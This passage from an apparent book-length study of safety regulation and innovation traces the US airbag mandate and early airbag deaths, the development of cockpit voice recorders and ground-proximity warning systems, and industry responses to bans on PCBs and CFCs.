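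State Farm, a large insurer, challenged the decision and won. In June 1983 the Supreme Court said that the industry had "waged the regulatory equivalent of war against the airbag" and lost, and that carmakers' poor choice of belts was no reason to abandon the standard. If detachable belts did not work, the agency should at least have considered requiring airbags alone, and its statement did not discuss that option. All nine justices agreed on this point, but four thought the agency had adequately explained its doubts about the belts, and Justice Rehnquist added that a new administration may reasonably weigh costs and benefits differently. The Court sent the question back to the agency without ordering anyone to fit airbags.

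In July 1984 Transportation Secretary Elizabeth Dole issued a new rule requiring passive restraints in 10 percent of each carmaker's cars for the 1987 model year and in all of them by 1990. Automatic belts still qualified, but a car with airbags earned extra credit. Dole also promised to cancel the rule if states with two-thirds of the population required people to wear seat belts by April 1989, which gave carmakers a reason to support state belt laws.

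### Mercedes, Ford and Chrysler

Mercedes-Benz had brought the airbag back before any of this was settled. The first production S-Class with an airbag left its German factory in 1980, after more than 13 years of development, according to *Thirty years of saving lives* (Frost, 2010). American buyers could order one from the 1984 model year for $800 to $900. Mercedes advertised the airbag with slow-motion crash tests and presented it as a supplement to the seat belt, whereas regulators in the 1970s had hoped it would make the belt unnecessary.

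Ford then offered airbags as an option on two inexpensive models, the Tempo and the Topaz, after the federal government had ordered more than 5,000 airbag Tempos. The option cost $815 on its own and less in a package. Ford sold 10,000 to 12,000 airbag cars in the first year without advertising, about as many as GM had sold in three years. Demand seems to have grown since the 1970s, because Ford sold this many even though some buyers again reported that dealers tried to discourage them.

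The largest change came from Iacocca, who by then ran Chrysler. In 1988 he announced that all its American-built cars would have a driver's airbag by 1990, and he appeared in television commercials with people who had survived crashes because of one. He had little left to lose by changing sides, because the 1984 rule already obliged Chrysler to fit some passive restraint and buyers disliked the automatic belts. As in the heater example, the mandate had removed the option of fitting nothing. Airbags also set Chrysler apart from Japanese makers, which had them in only 6 percent of their American sales in 1990, compared with a third for domestic makers. By 1992 the Japanese makers had overtaken the domestic ones.

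Abeles and colleagues give annual sales figures from which the following shares of new passenger cars can be calculated.

| Model year | Automatic belts | Driver's airbag | Passenger's airbag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1987 | 15% | 1% | 0% |
| 1990 | 65% | 25% | 0.2% |
| 1991 | 62% | 37% | 1% |
| 1993 | 29% | 59% | 15% |
| 1995 | 0% | 93% | 83% |
| 1997 | 0% | 99% | 99% |

In December 1991 Congress passed a law requiring airbags in both front seats of all cars made after 1 September 1997, and of light trucks a year later. By then the driver's airbag was spreading quickly, and the law mostly confirmed what carmakers were already doing under the 1984 rule. Hardly any cars had a passenger's airbag, so much more of the credit for that one is due to the law, as is more of the responsibility for what happened next.

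### Deaths from first-generation airbags

NHTSA confirmed the first death caused by an airbag in 1991 and the first such death of a child in 1993. Its investigators repeatedly found that the bag had struck someone who was already in its path, in a minor or moderate crash that the person should have survived. Babies in rear-facing seats had their heads close to the dashboard, unbelted children slid forward when the driver braked, and short drivers, mostly women, sat close to the wheel.

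NHTSA's *Special Crash Investigations* (2010) attributes more than 290 deaths since 1990 to frontal airbags in such crashes. About 68 percent of the dead were passengers, and more than 90 percent of those passengers were children and infants, which implies roughly 180 child and infant deaths. More than 80 percent of the dead were unbelted or wrongly restrained, and nearly 90 percent died in vehicles made before 1998.

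The basic danger was already known. Ford had seen it in dummies in 1969, and Carey said that Eaton had told carmakers and regulators that unbelted or badly positioned children could be at risk. GM and Volvo had given similar warnings. When GM investigated crashes of its airbag cars from the 1970s, it found that the passenger's bag reduced severe injuries by an estimated 16 percent but increased lesser ones by about 34 percent, often because the bag had hit someone out of position. The companies that opposed the rule had an interest in stressing such risks, but they were right about this one.

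The rule made the problem worse because it was meant to protect unbelted adults. Stopping an unbelted adult takes more force than assisting a belt, and that force was too much for a child. GM had reduced this conflict in 1974 with a passenger airbag that used an extra charge only in severe crashes. According to Chris Caruso, a GM airbag engineer who appears in Retro Report's film, the company's 1992 systems were "crude" single-stage designs. Two-stage inflation returned about a decade later as part of the remedy.

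In response, NHTSA joined carmakers, suppliers and insurers in a 1996 campaign to move children to the back seat and increase belt use. In March 1997 the agency allowed a gentler certification test so that carmakers could weaken their airbags. The redesigned bags of 1998 and 1999 had 13 to 16 percent less peak pressure and filled 24 to 30 percent less abruptly. A May 2000 rule required all light vehicles to have "advanced" airbags, which limit the risk to children and small adults, by September 2007. Many of these adjust their force to the crash or do not inflate when a child is in the seat.

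Confirmed deaths fell to two in 2007 and one in 2008, all in older vehicles. The redesign accounts for only part of the decline, since the share of children up to age three who rode in front fell from 26 percent in 1995 to 8 percent in 2001 in the three states that NHTSA studied. Deaths in that age group fell by about two-thirds over the same years.

NHTSA estimates that frontal airbags saved 27,022 people between 1987 and July 2008, or about 90 for each person they killed. Investigators confirmed the deaths caused by airbags one at a time, but the number of lives saved comes from a statistical estimate that airbags reduce the risk of death by 11 percent across all crashes. The insurers' research institute IIHS reports a more recent NHTSA estimate of 4,330 lives saved in 2019 and 70,059 in total. The 2019 figure is well below the 12,000 lives a year that NHTSA predicted in 1977 for passive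 restraints. Most people now wear belts, which prevent many of the deaths that regulators once expected airbags to prevent.

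## Flight recorders and ground-proximity warnings in aviation

Suppliers did much of the engineering for the airbag, but buyers could get one only if a carmaker chose to fit it. Airlines are expert customers that can order equipment directly from its makers, so suppliers can reach them without the aircraft manufacturers' help. Two safety devices spread under these conditions: the flight recorder, which preserves evidence about a crash, and the ground-proximity warning system, which alerts pilots who are about to fly into the ground.

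### American recorders before Warren

A "black box" today usually means two devices: a flight data recorder, which stores instrument readings, and a cockpit voice recorder, which stores what the crew say. American regulators and engineers had been working on data recorders for more than a decade before David Warren, an Australian chemist, proposed recording voices, though popular histories often credit him with both devices. According to *Study and Design of Flight Data Recording Systems for Military Aircraft* (Baetz, 1976), a 1941 rule required American airliners to record their altitude and the times when the radio transmitter went on or off. Regulators withdrew it in 1944 because airlines could not maintain the recorders or get spare parts. A second rule, in 1947, lasted ten months because no suitable recorder existed.

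James Ryan, an engineering professor at the University of Minnesota, designed a recorder that could survive a crash. He worked on it after the war for General Mills, a food company that had made precision equipment for the armed forces. According to HistoryNet, a small electric motor drew a strip of aluminium foil through the recorder at about four inches an hour, and separate styluses marked altitude, airspeed and vertical acceleration on it. The recorder could run for 300 hours without servicing, and the foil could withstand 1,000 degrees for half an hour.

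General Mills sold the design to the aircraft maker Lockheed. In 1957 regulators again required recorders, on large airliners that flew above 25,000 feet, and this time the rule lasted. Lockheed, Sundstrand and Fairchild all made foil recorders. Baetz reports that American investigators reviewed 509 accidents between 1959 and 1973 involving aircraft with foil recorders, and that malfunction or damage made the data unreadable in only 8 percent. But the foil did not record what the crew had seen or said.

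### Warren's wire recorder

Warren worked on fuels at the Aeronautical Research Laboratories, a government establishment in Melbourne. In 1953 he attended a meeting about the Comet, the first jet airliner, one of which had broken up over India. Two more broke up over the Mediterranean in early 1954. According to Sear (2001), *The ARL 'Black Box' Flight Recorder*, a history based on the laboratory's letters and on interviews, dozens of experts at the meeting were offering theories that nobody could test when someone asked whether a hijacker might have been responsible. Warren thought of the Minifon, a pocket dictation machine he had seen at a trade fair, which recorded sound on magnetised steel wire. He reasoned that if a passenger had been dictating into one, investigators might have recovered the wire and heard what happened.

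Warren's superior told him to leave the idea of recording cockpit conversation to the instruments group and go back to blowing up fuel tanks. A new supervisor, Tom Keeble, encouraged him to write it up, and Warren did so in April 1954. He proposed a closed loop of steel wire that would pass an erasing head and then a recording head every two minutes. The loop would always hold the last two minutes of conversation, and a crash would stop it. Warren reasoned that pilots usually notice trouble and mention it before a crash. If an explosion gave no warning, the recording would contain ordinary conversation, the start of a bang and then nothing, which would also help investigators.

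Keeble obtained a Minifon by passing it off as stationery. On the first test flights engine noise drowned out the voices, so Warren tried directional microphones and filters. He also added instrument readings, recorded as beeps outside the range of the human voice, with a louder beep for a higher reading. The instrument maker Tych Mirfield, who had wanted £1,000, built a prototype for £600, the most Keeble could spend without asking head office. It stored four hours of data from eight instruments, with an error of about 5 percent, on wire in a fireproof box of asbestos and steel. Wire was easier than plastic tape to protect from fire and impact.

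### Why there were no takers

Warren's memo went to airlines, regulators and laboratories in several countries, and for months nobody answered. In late 1955 a Commonwealth research council discussed his proposal and decided to do nothing because of "practical difficulties". John Bibo, an airline engineer who was at the meeting, later called the proposal a solution looking for a problem. Australia had few crashes, and its experts were preoccupied with metal fatigue, which turned out to have destroyed the Comets.

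Australia's Department of Civil Aviation wrote in 1958 that the flight recorder had "little immediate use in civil aircraft". Sear points out that the same letter offered to arrange trials if the laboratory developed the device further, though newspapers have quoted the phrase ever since as proof of official short-sightedness. Peter Langford, who wrote the letter, later explained that his department's job was to prevent crashes, and that an aircraft was "no less likely to crash because it had a recorder installed". There was a serious economic obstacle as well as a bureaucratic one. A recorder protects later flights, including those of rival airlines, so the airline that buys it pays for a benefit that goes mostly to others.

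The air force told Warren that a recorder would yield "more expletives than explanations". Pilots worried about privacy, and their union compared the recorder to a spy flying alongside the pilot and feared that employers and courts would use the recordings. Warren had foreseen the objection and answered that the recorder's short loop would erase everything by the time the aircraft had taxied in. The dispute lasted until 1984, when Australian law barred the use of recordings in criminal cases and disciplinary action against crew members.

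Manufacturers doubted that there was a market. The British company EMI took over development at the end of 1958 and withdrew six months later, when its financial staff decided that the costs would probably equal or exceed the profit. Schofield, who worked as Warren's assistant in the 1960s, recalls a commercial estimate of six recorders a year worldwide, which assumed that only new types of aircraft would carry them during proving flights. The department would not require recorders until a company could supply them, and without that requirement companies would not make them.

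### The Mackay crash and the American order

In June 1960 a Fokker Friendship airliner crashed into the sea off Mackay, Queensland, killing all 29 people on board. A board of inquiry under Justice Spicer could not establish the cause. Sear found that Spicer only recommended further research and that the minister for civil aviation, Shane Paltridge, announced the requirement for airlines to fit recorders. Museums Victoria's *The Black Box Flight Recorder*, like many popular accounts, attributes the requirement to Spicer. In March 1961 Paltridge set a deadline of January 1963, which made Australia the first country to require cockpit voice recorders.

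The laboratory had meanwhile given Warren three electronics specialists. They encoded each reading as a number of cycles in a tone instead of as the tone's loudness, which cut the error to about 1 percent and allowed 24 readings a second. The complete system worked on its first test flight, in March 1962. By then Australia's two main domestic airlines had ordered 70 sets of equipment from an American company, United Data Control.

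Langford insisted that the airlines had been free to choose. Sear considers this incomplete, because the department had asked for a separate voice channel for each of four microphones, which tape could provide and a single wire could not. Its director-general had also told the airlines that he did not expect the laboratory's recorder to be in production by the deadline. United Data Control's Australian agent was a subsidiary of Ansett-ANA, one of the two airlines, which may also have influenced the choice. The American recorders failed so often that the department postponed the voice requirement beyond November 1966. An Ansett-ANA airliner that crashed near Winton, Queensland, in September 1966 therefore carried no voice recorder.

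Warren's design reached the market through S. Davall & Sons, a British manufacturer that approached the laboratory in 1963. Davall offered £5,000 and a royalty of 7.5 percent, but it wanted exclusive rights, and the Australian government would license only British production. Australia's position was weak because the laboratory had published its work, and a patent attorney had advised that this ruled out a valid patent. Sear thinks Davall lost interest in a deal with the Australians mainly because it lost an airline contract to another British company, Plessey. Davall went ahead without a licence, and Schofield puts the total paid to Australia at £1,000.

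A wire recorder that Davall made with Plessey survived a crash at London Airport in October 1965. Davall advertised it as "crash proven" and in 1967 released the "Red Egg", which many airlines installed. Warren, an outsider, had conceived the voice recorder, but he depended on established manufacturers to sell it and on governments to create demand. The replacement effect had little to do with the delay, because few of the companies that turned him down had an older recorder to protect.

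### What the first ground-proximity warning measured

Don Bateman, an electrical engineer, worked on preventing "controlled flight into terrain", in which a crew flies a sound aircraft into the ground or water without realising how close it is, usually at night or in cloud. Levin (2016), in *GPWS and Don Bateman*, reports that there was about one such fatal accident a month in the 1960s and 1970s and that no other kind killed more people in jetliners. Bateman had left Boeing for United Control, an aircraft electronics maker founded in Seattle by former Boeing engineers. In the 1960s he worked on the problem with Scandinavian Airlines, which had lost an aircraft this way in Turkey in 1960.

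Bateman's device used the radio altimeter, which bounces radio waves off the ground to measure the aircraft's height above the surface directly below. An ordinary altimeter gives height above sea level, so it does not register a rising hillside. The device combined the radio altimeter's reading with the rate of descent to calculate how quickly the gap was closing, whether the aircraft was sinking or the ground was rising. It also took account of the landing gear and flaps, since an aircraft that is close to the ground but not set up for landing is probably in the wrong place. When the combination became dangerous, a warning light came on and an alarm sounded. On later versions, the alarm was a voice saying "Pull up!"

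The main weakness of the early ground-proximity warning system was that it measured only downwards. Suppose an airliner is flying level at 250 knots, or about 420 feet a second, and is 2,500 feet above the ground when the ground begins to rise. If the slope climbs one foot for every five feet forward, the gap closes by 84 feet a second and the aircraft hits the slope after 30 seconds. If it climbs one foot for every foot forward, the crew has six seconds, and if the aircraft is approaching a vertical cliff, the system gives no warning. According to *Terrain Awareness and Warning System* (1998), a proposed rule from the US Federal Aviation Administration, pilot and aircraft together need about 12 to 15 seconds to respond to a warning.

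In 1971, two weeks after an Alaska Airlines jet hit a mountain near Juneau, killing all 111 people on board, Bateman had a pilot fly a small plane along the same path. The alarm went off in time for the small plane to climb away, but too late to have saved the airliner.

Making the ground-proximity warning system more sensitive would have produced more false alarms, and it already gave many. A radio altimeter can give the same readings over a ridge that the aircraft will clear as over the foot of a mountain. A normal landing is also a descent towards the ground, so designers made the warnings less sensitive when the wheels and flaps were down. As a result, a crew making a steady landing approach to a place with no runway could fly into the ground without a warning. The regulator worried about false alarms as well as missed warnings, because pilots who hear too many false alarms start to ignore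 the system or switch it off.

### The 1974 mandate

The FAA proposed requiring ground-proximity warnings on 12 September 1974. On 1 December a Trans World Airlines Boeing 727 flew into Mount Weather, in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Its radio altimeter was set to sound a horn at fixed heights, and the last warnings came only seconds before impact. The FAA issued the final rule on 18 December. The proposal predated the crash by almost three months, although Flight Safety Foundation's *'Inadequacies and … a Misunderstanding'* presents the crash as the impetus for a series of safety improvements, including this one. The final rule, published as the FAA's *Ground Proximity Warning Systems*, refers more generally to recent accidents. The crash may still have hurried the agency, which shortened the time airlines had to comply.

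Thirty-one people and organisations commented on the proposal, and 18 supported it. Several objected that pilots already had adequate instruments and procedures. The FAA agreed that these were enough if crews followed them, but replied that crews had still flown sound aircraft into the ground. The rule applied to large jet and turboprop airliners and required a warning that started automatically at any height below 2,500 feet and continued until the danger had passed.

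Airlines had until December 1975 to install the equipment. Their trade association reported that only 78.5 percent of its members' aircraft would have it by then, partly because some manufacturers delivered late. The FAA allowed extensions until June 1976. According to a chronology reproduced in aiREFORM's *This Day in FAA History*, all the major airlines had complied by the end of 1976. This mandate went more smoothly than the airbag rule because a supplier already had a working device that cost little compared with an airliner and did not require airlines to redesign their aircraft.

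### Adding a map

Bateman's long-term solution was to store a map of the world's terrain in the device, so that it could compare the aircraft's path with the ground ahead. But in the 1970s there was no satellite positioning, and much of the necessary data was secret. The Soviet Union had been mapping the world in detail since the 1920s, and its maps came up for sale when it collapsed in 1991. Bateman sent an employee to Russia to find them. Aviation Week's *Don Bateman, 'Father' Of Terrain Awareness Warning Systems, Dies At 91* reports that American officials eventually released data as well, and that Bateman had also hired students to search old German maps.

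The enhanced system, which went on sale in 1996, takes the aircraft's position from satellite navigation or the flight computer and checks the projected path against the stored terrain. It gives a first alert about 60 seconds before a possible impact and a second about 30 seconds before. The manufacturer chose these times to balance early warning against false alarms. A cockpit screen also shows high ground in yellow and red, so pilots can see a mountain and turn away before any alarm sounds.

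The FAA commissioned the Volpe Center, a federal research centre, to estimate what difference the enhanced system would make. The centre examined nine airline and charter accidents and concluded that the enhanced system could probably have prevented all of them. In seven, it would have given the crew over 20 seconds more warning than the old system. A separate computer study of 44 crashes of business and private aircraft that had neither system estimated that the old one could have prevented 33 and the new one 42.

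These estimates of what crews would have done may be optimistic, because the old system should already have prevented four of the nine accidents Volpe studied. In two of those four it had malfunctioned or been disconnected, and in the other two the crew did not respond decisively to the warning. The researchers thought the continuous map might matter more than the earlier alarms, since it would reduce the need for a last-minute reaction.

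### American Airlines and the second mandate

By the 1990s Bateman's employer had become part of Sundstrand, an aerospace manufacturer, and was an incumbent. The replacement effect would discourage it from developing a successor to its own warning system, but having an established product could also give it a reason to do so. American airlines had already bought the old device because the law required it, so the remaining sales came mostly from new aircraft and spare parts. The company could sell a better device to the same fleets again.

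There is little evidence that Sundstrand's senior managers reasoned this way. Frank Daly, the division's director of engineering, told Levin that the terrain data cost millions of dollars while the technology was still unproven. He said he was not very open with senior management about it and sometimes hid the cost in other accounts. Bateman's team had other advantages of an established supplier, including customers who already used its equipment and years of contact with accident investigators. A few determined engineers contributed at least as much to its success as corporate strategy did.

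Customers were the greater obstacle. Daly recalled that on a sales visit to American Airlines, a senior executive angrily told him the airline did not want another box or the trouble of replacing the existing one. United Airlines, whose safety director had been pressing Bateman for improvements, agreed to help test the system, but most other airlines refused.

On 20 December 1995 an American Airlines Boeing 757 was approaching Cali, in Colombia, when a pilot entered the wrong data into the flight computer and the aircraft turned towards mountains in the dark. The old warning system sounded 13 seconds before impact, and 159 people died. According to Bateman and Daly, the airline wanted the new device within days. Lopez, a journalist at the aviation magazine Flight International, reports that American, Alaska, Delta and United had adopted it before the FAA proposed a rule, and puts the average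 price at $92,500 per aircraft and the cost of retrofitting US fleets at $600 million or more.

The rule followed in March 2000 and took effect a year later. The FAA's *Terrain Awareness and Warning System* (2000) describes more than 200 comments, about half of them from people involved in parachuting, who argued that they flew in clear weather close to their home airfields. The agency exempted them. It also allowed simpler equipment on small aircraft and extended the requirement to all turbine-powered aircraft with six or more passenger seats. Voluntary adoption by the largest airlines had therefore started the spread of the enhanced system, and the mandate brought in the operators least likely to buy it.

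### How much the warnings helped

Aviation Week reports that airlines had about 1.5 of these accidents per million departures when Bateman began work in the 1960s, and 0.15 by 2015. It adds that most of the remaining accidents happened in places where the warning systems were not compulsory. Levin reported in 2016 that no American commercial passenger aircraft with the enhanced system or a competing one had suffered a fatal crash of this type since the requirement took effect in 2001.

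Other changes over the same half-century also made such crashes less likely. After the Mount Weather accident, the FAA told controllers to give altitude restrictions during certain approaches, clarified what pilots should do once cleared to approach, and set up a programme for reporting hazards before they caused accidents. Navigation equipment also became much more precise. The warning systems probably account for much of the improvement, because they directly addressed the crew's lack of awareness and because the accidents persisted where the systems were absent. But places without a mandate may also have had older aircraft, worse radar coverage and less training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the warning systems.

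Honeywell said it had documented 20 cases in which the enhanced ground-proximity warning system saved an airliner from certain disaster during the system's first five years. This is the manufacturer's own count, and it is hard to know what the crews would have noticed without the alarm.

### From small supplier to Honeywell

United Control's business changed hands several times. In January 1993 Sundstrand reached a preliminary agreement to sell the division, which had about 1,300 employees, to Rockwell for $225 million, according to The Seattle Times' *Sundstrand To Sell Redmond Subsidiary* (1993). That sale evidently fell through, because the next owner was AlliedSignal, which later became Honeywell. Bateman stayed throughout, and his team usually had fewer than ten people. By 2016 aircraft carried 45,000 of the enhanced units, worth more than $4 billion at list prices.

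A small supplier's invention had become an established product of Honeywell, one of the industry's largest companies, much as SawStop went from a challenger to a company with its own saws to protect. The FAA expected several designs to qualify, so its requirement specified what a system must do and used a generic name for it. Other manufacturers now sell similar systems, although Honeywell credits Bateman with more than 40 American patents on terrain avoidance and other inventions.

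Bateman's team kept adding warnings to the same device. A runway-awareness warning alerts pilots when they approach a runway on the ground or are not lined up with one in the air. Another detects a landing that is too fast or too far along the runway, and a third tells pilots which way to roll if the aircraft banks too steeply. In 2023 any aircraft with the device could add all of them, but regulators did not require them and most airlines did not have the runway-awareness warning, according to Gates in *Don Bateman saved more lives than anyone in aviation history*. Airlines and aircraft makers wanted to avoid the extra pilot training. Boeing fitted the roll warning to new 737s after one rolled over and crashed in Russia in 2008, but older 737s did not get it.

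The runway and roll warnings came from the same trusted supplier and ran on equipment that airlines already owned, which removed most of the usual objections to cost and unproven technology. They still spread slowly. Runway and roll accidents may be less common than crashes into mountains once were, which would have given airlines less reason to hurry. But the slow spread also suggests that airlines' reluctance to change cockpit procedures can hold back a safety improvement even when an incumbent invented it and wants to sell it.

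## Substitutes for banned chemicals

A ban on a hazardous chemical takes away the maker's product, whereas carmakers could keep selling cars after fitting airbags and airlines could keep flying aircraft after installing recorders. After a ban, as in the heater example, incumbents and newcomers have equal reason to develop a substitute. Nicholas Ashford and his colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) argued that newcomers are often better placed to do so, because firms in a mature industry find it hard to make products very different from their existing ones.

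### Rigid industries and strict rules

Ashford's theory builds on a model of how industries age by the management scholars William Abernathy and James Utterback. While a technology is young, firms compete on how well their products work, so they change them often, using general-purpose equipment that keeps the changes cheap. Once a design has settled, firms compete on price and work mainly on improving production. Eventually the industry makes a standard product in large automated plants that can make little else. Ashford calls such an industry rigid.

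Ashford and Heaton (1983), in *Regulation and Technological Innovation in the Chemical Industry*, argued that radical change in a rigid industry tends to come from outside it, because established firms have too much invested in the old technology, economically and intellectually. The makers of vacuum tubes did not develop the transistor, and the makers of mechanical adding machines did not develop the computer. The economic part of this argument resembles the replacement effect, which a ban removes. The intellectual part would still apply after a ban, because a company's chemists and plants would still be suited to the old product.

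Outsiders will not develop a substitute unless they are fairly certain of a market for it. A ban gives them that certainty, but rules that change unpredictably do not.

The theory also predicts that product rules, which restrict what companies may sell, usually lead to new products, while process rules, which limit pollution or workers' exposure during manufacture, usually lead to changes in manufacturing. Ashford sorted the responses by how new they were into diffusion of existing technology, incremental innovation, which adapts that technology, and radical innovation, which is a major shift to something else.

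How far companies go in developing substitutes depends mostly on how stringent the rule is. A rule is stringent if companies cannot meet it with existing technology or if it requires a large cut in exposure. American asbestos firms met a mild 1972 limit on airborne fibres by installing hoods and vacuum systems, so few looked for a replacement. But Sweden banned many uses of asbestos, and several substitutes appeared there, many of them developed by American firms.

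### Ten American regulations

Ashford and colleagues reviewed ten American regulations in 1985 to test the theory. They classified each by type of rule, stringency and the industry's main responses. The table gives the most innovative response in each case.

| Hazard | Type of rule | Serious doubt that firms could comply | Most innovative response | Who made the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCBs | Product | Yes | Radical | Makers of silicones, other chemicals and electrical equipment |
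| CFCs in aerosols | Product | Yes | Radical | Firms outside the chemical industry |
| Mercury in paint | Product | No | Diffusion | Paint makers |
| Lead in paint | Product | No | Diffusion | Paint makers |
| Lead in petrol | Product | No | Incremental | Oil refiners |
| Mercury from chlorine plants | Process | No | Incremental | Chlorine makers |
| Lead in workplaces | Process | Yes | Radical | Smelters and battery makers |
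| Vinyl chloride | Process | Yes | Incremental | Plastics makers |
| Cotton dust in workplaces | Process | No | Diffusion | Textile mills |
| Asbestos in workplaces | Process | No | Diffusion | Asbestos firms |

Three of the ten rules brought radical innovation, and all three were among the four that many people had doubted industry could meet. This fits the claim about stringency, though strict rules did not always require invention. Paint makers could meet the very strict paint rules with compounds already in use.

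The claim about outsiders has less support, because radical change came from outside the regulated industry in only two cases. Under the workplace lead rule, smelting companies themselves developed a process that turns lead ore into metal in one step, and battery makers sped up their move to smaller batteries with less lead. Ashford and colleagues took this as evidence that a strict rule can revive a rigid industry. That is plausible, but a theory that allows radical change to come from inside or outside the industry is hard to refute.

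Ashford and colleagues also did not explain why they picked these ten rules from those made after 1970 under the main federal environmental and safety laws. They admitted that their statement of the facts was "somewhat subjective and impressionistic" and that nobody had tested the model statistically since an earlier study, which had covered four of the same substances (lead, mercury, PCBs and vinyl chloride).

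That earlier study, *The Effects of Health and Environmental Regulation on Technological Change* (Ashford and Heaton, 1979), was more systematic and less encouraging for outsiders. It drew on 50 interviews, 40 of them with randomly chosen companies, and identified 121 separate responses to regulation. A large majority of the responses came from inside the regulated industries, and almost all fell into the least novel category. The researchers had expected outsiders to supply a larger share of product changes than of process changes, but found the opposite. The few radically new technologies came from outsiders, and most of them failed. Because the random sample consisted of companies in the regulated industries, it probably missed some of what outsiders did.

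### PCBs

PCBs (polychlorinated biphenyls) are chlorine-based compounds that manufacturers used mainly as insulating fluids in transformers and capacitors. They persist in the environment and are associated with cancer. In the United States only Monsanto made them. The Food and Drug Administration began checking food for PCBs in 1968, and in 1970, before any rule existed, Monsanto began selling them only for use in sealed electrical equipment. In 1976 Monsanto announced that it would close its plant in a year. Congress passed a law that year to phase in a ban on making PCBs, but the plant closed before the ban took effect.

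Monsanto's withdrawal, more than the ban itself, forced electrical companies to find other fluids. They could have imported PCBs, but almost none did. According to Ashford and Heaton's interviews, they feared lawsuits and bad publicity. Ashford counts the case as a response to regulation because government scrutiny came first. This is reasonable, but "product ban" in this case covers a decade of official concern, publicity and legal risk.

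Companies first tried to keep using PCBs while reducing the harm. Monsanto introduced a mixture that broke down more easily, and the capacitor maker Westinghouse designed a capacitor that needed 66 percent less PCB fluid. Both efforts ended when substitutes arrived. For transformers, Dow Corning and General Electric independently developed a silicone fluid. Capacitor makers developed two of the four new capacitor fluids, and chemical companies developed the other two jointly with capacitor makers. The new capacitor fluids burned more easily than PCBs, so the manufacturers added a pressure switch to prevent explosions.

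The case fits the prediction that substitutes come from outside the industry that made the hazard, but the outsiders were large companies from other lines of business, including oil companies. Dow Corning and GE already produced silicones. Both were diversifying entrants to the market for insulating fluids, and Methe and colleagues would have counted them as established firms.

GE also made transformers, so it was part of the industry that bought PCBs. The best way to protect this established product was to find another fluid. A customer that needs a substitute to keep selling its own product may have more reason to develop one than any newcomer.

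Ashford attributes Monsanto's departure to rigidity. But Monsanto had looked for substitutes before it left, so it may have concluded that companies with experience in silicones and electrical equipment had a better chance of finding them.

### The aerosol ban

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are compounds of chlorine, fluorine and carbon that do not burn and are barely toxic. Researchers at General Motors discovered their usefulness in the 1920s, and the chemical company DuPont sold them as Freon for use in refrigerators, aerosol cans and insulating foam, and for cleaning electronic parts. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere and release chlorine there. Each chlorine atom could destroy many molecules of ozone, the gas that shields the earth from ultraviolet radiation.

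American agencies banned CFCs in aerosols in 1978. American Cyanamid, a chemical company that did not make CFCs, developed a propellant based on carbon dioxide. Companies outside the chemical industry developed the pump spray, which needs no propellant and cost less than CFCs. Ashford and colleagues classed the carbon dioxide propellant as an incremental innovation and the pump spray as a radical one.

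The ban deserves only part of the credit, because companies began dropping CFC propellants before it. In 1975 Johnson Wax, a large maker of household products, announced that it would stop using them, and other companies followed. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) reports that this put as much as a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk. Oregon banned CFC aerosols and New York required labels on them while federal agencies were still considering a rule. DuPont complained that the schedule left it without a short-term replacement propellant.

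Outsiders had an unusually good opportunity here because hairspray buyers do not care what propels the spray. A mechanical device could therefore replace a chemical, and someone who knew no fluorine chemistry could make it.

### Why DuPont and ICI led on refrigerants

Refrigerators and air conditioners posed a harder problem, since they need a working fluid that does not poison people or catch fire. Established CFC makers, led by DuPont and the British company ICI, developed the main replacements. Ashford's theory would predict the opposite for a rigid industry selling a bulk product.

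DuPont spent about $70 million on substitutes for CFCs in the second half of the 1970s, according to Falkner's *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (2005). Dialogue Earth reports that the company identified HFC-134a, which became the leading substitute, in 1976 and patented a way to make it in 1980. DuPont then stopped funding the research. New scientific reports had lowered the expected ozone loss from 10-15 percent to 2-4 percent, the Reagan administration did not want more rules, and customers would not pay extra while CFCs remained legal. Richard Heckert, a senior DuPont executive, later wrote that the substitutes "could never hope to compete because they were more expensive".

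In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The next year two DuPont scientists calculated that growing CFC production would cause significant ozone loss under almost every scenario they tried, and in September 1986 the company announced its support for international limits. The Montreal Protocol followed a year later. According to *The Refrigerator Revolution*, industrial countries first agreed to halve CFC production by 1999 and later to end it by 1996. In March 1988 DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs. The business school INSEAD (2026) credits this decision with speeding up change across the industry.

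Maxwell and Briscoe attribute DuPont's change of position largely to profit. The common CFCs earned little, because the loss of the aerosol market had left American producers with too much capacity and inflation-adjusted prices had not risen for more than a decade. DuPont expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much and to face fewer competitors, since making them took advanced chemical engineering and plants costing hundreds of millions of dollars. Refrigerator makers could afford the higher price because the fluid was a small part of a refrigerator's cost. But they would pay it only if CFCs were unavailable everywhere, which required an international rule.

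The replacement effect was weak here because the old product earned little and the new one promised much more. The CFC makers' existing skills also mattered. These companies looked first for "drop-in" replacements that customers could use in much the same way as CFCs, and the most likely candidates were close chemical relatives of CFCs. The CFC makers knew this chemistry and had worked closely with refrigerator companies for years. Small producers could not afford to keep up. DuPont alone spent over $30 million on the search in 1988 and over $45 million in 1989.

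Some accounts say that DuPont backed the treaty because it already had a secret breakthrough. Grist (2011) traces the claim to a 1993 paper whose researchers interviewed executives at ICI, DuPont's rival, and argues that the threat of regulation drove the research. The 1980 patent does not settle the question, because DuPont knew of a promising molecule but did not yet have a commercial process or a market. It restarted its programme in 1986, when regulation looked likely, and announced in 1989 that it would begin commercial production by the end of 1990. At most, the early work gave DuPont confidence that it would do well in a race to develop substitutes. European producers suspected as much and were slow to follow its lead.

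The companies also cooperated where they were not competing. Thirteen producers founded joint programmes in 1987 and 1988 to test the toxicity and environmental effects of the new compounds, which saved them from duplicating the work.

Because established firms led the development of substitutes, they also influenced the rules. Governments never seriously considered setting up their own research programmes, so they relied on the chemical companies to tell them what was feasible. Falkner found that national positions followed company strategies. DuPont and the French company Atochem expanded production of HCFCs, which contain chlorine but damage ozone less than CFCs do, and the United States and France were reluctant to restrict HCFCs. ICI moved more decisively to HFCs, which contain no chlorine, and the other European countries pressed for an early end to some of the transitional chemicals.

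### When the substitute is also hazardous

Scientists warned as early as 1988 that HCFC-22, one of the main stopgaps, might soon be unacceptable, but producers and officials wanted quick replacements and largely ignored the warning. HFCs solved the ozone problem but contributed to global warming. Harvard's *DuPont and Honeywell* puts their warming effect at a thousand times that of carbon dioxide, and about 140 countries later agreed to phase them out too. Honeywell and Chemours, which DuPont had spun off, supported that agreement.

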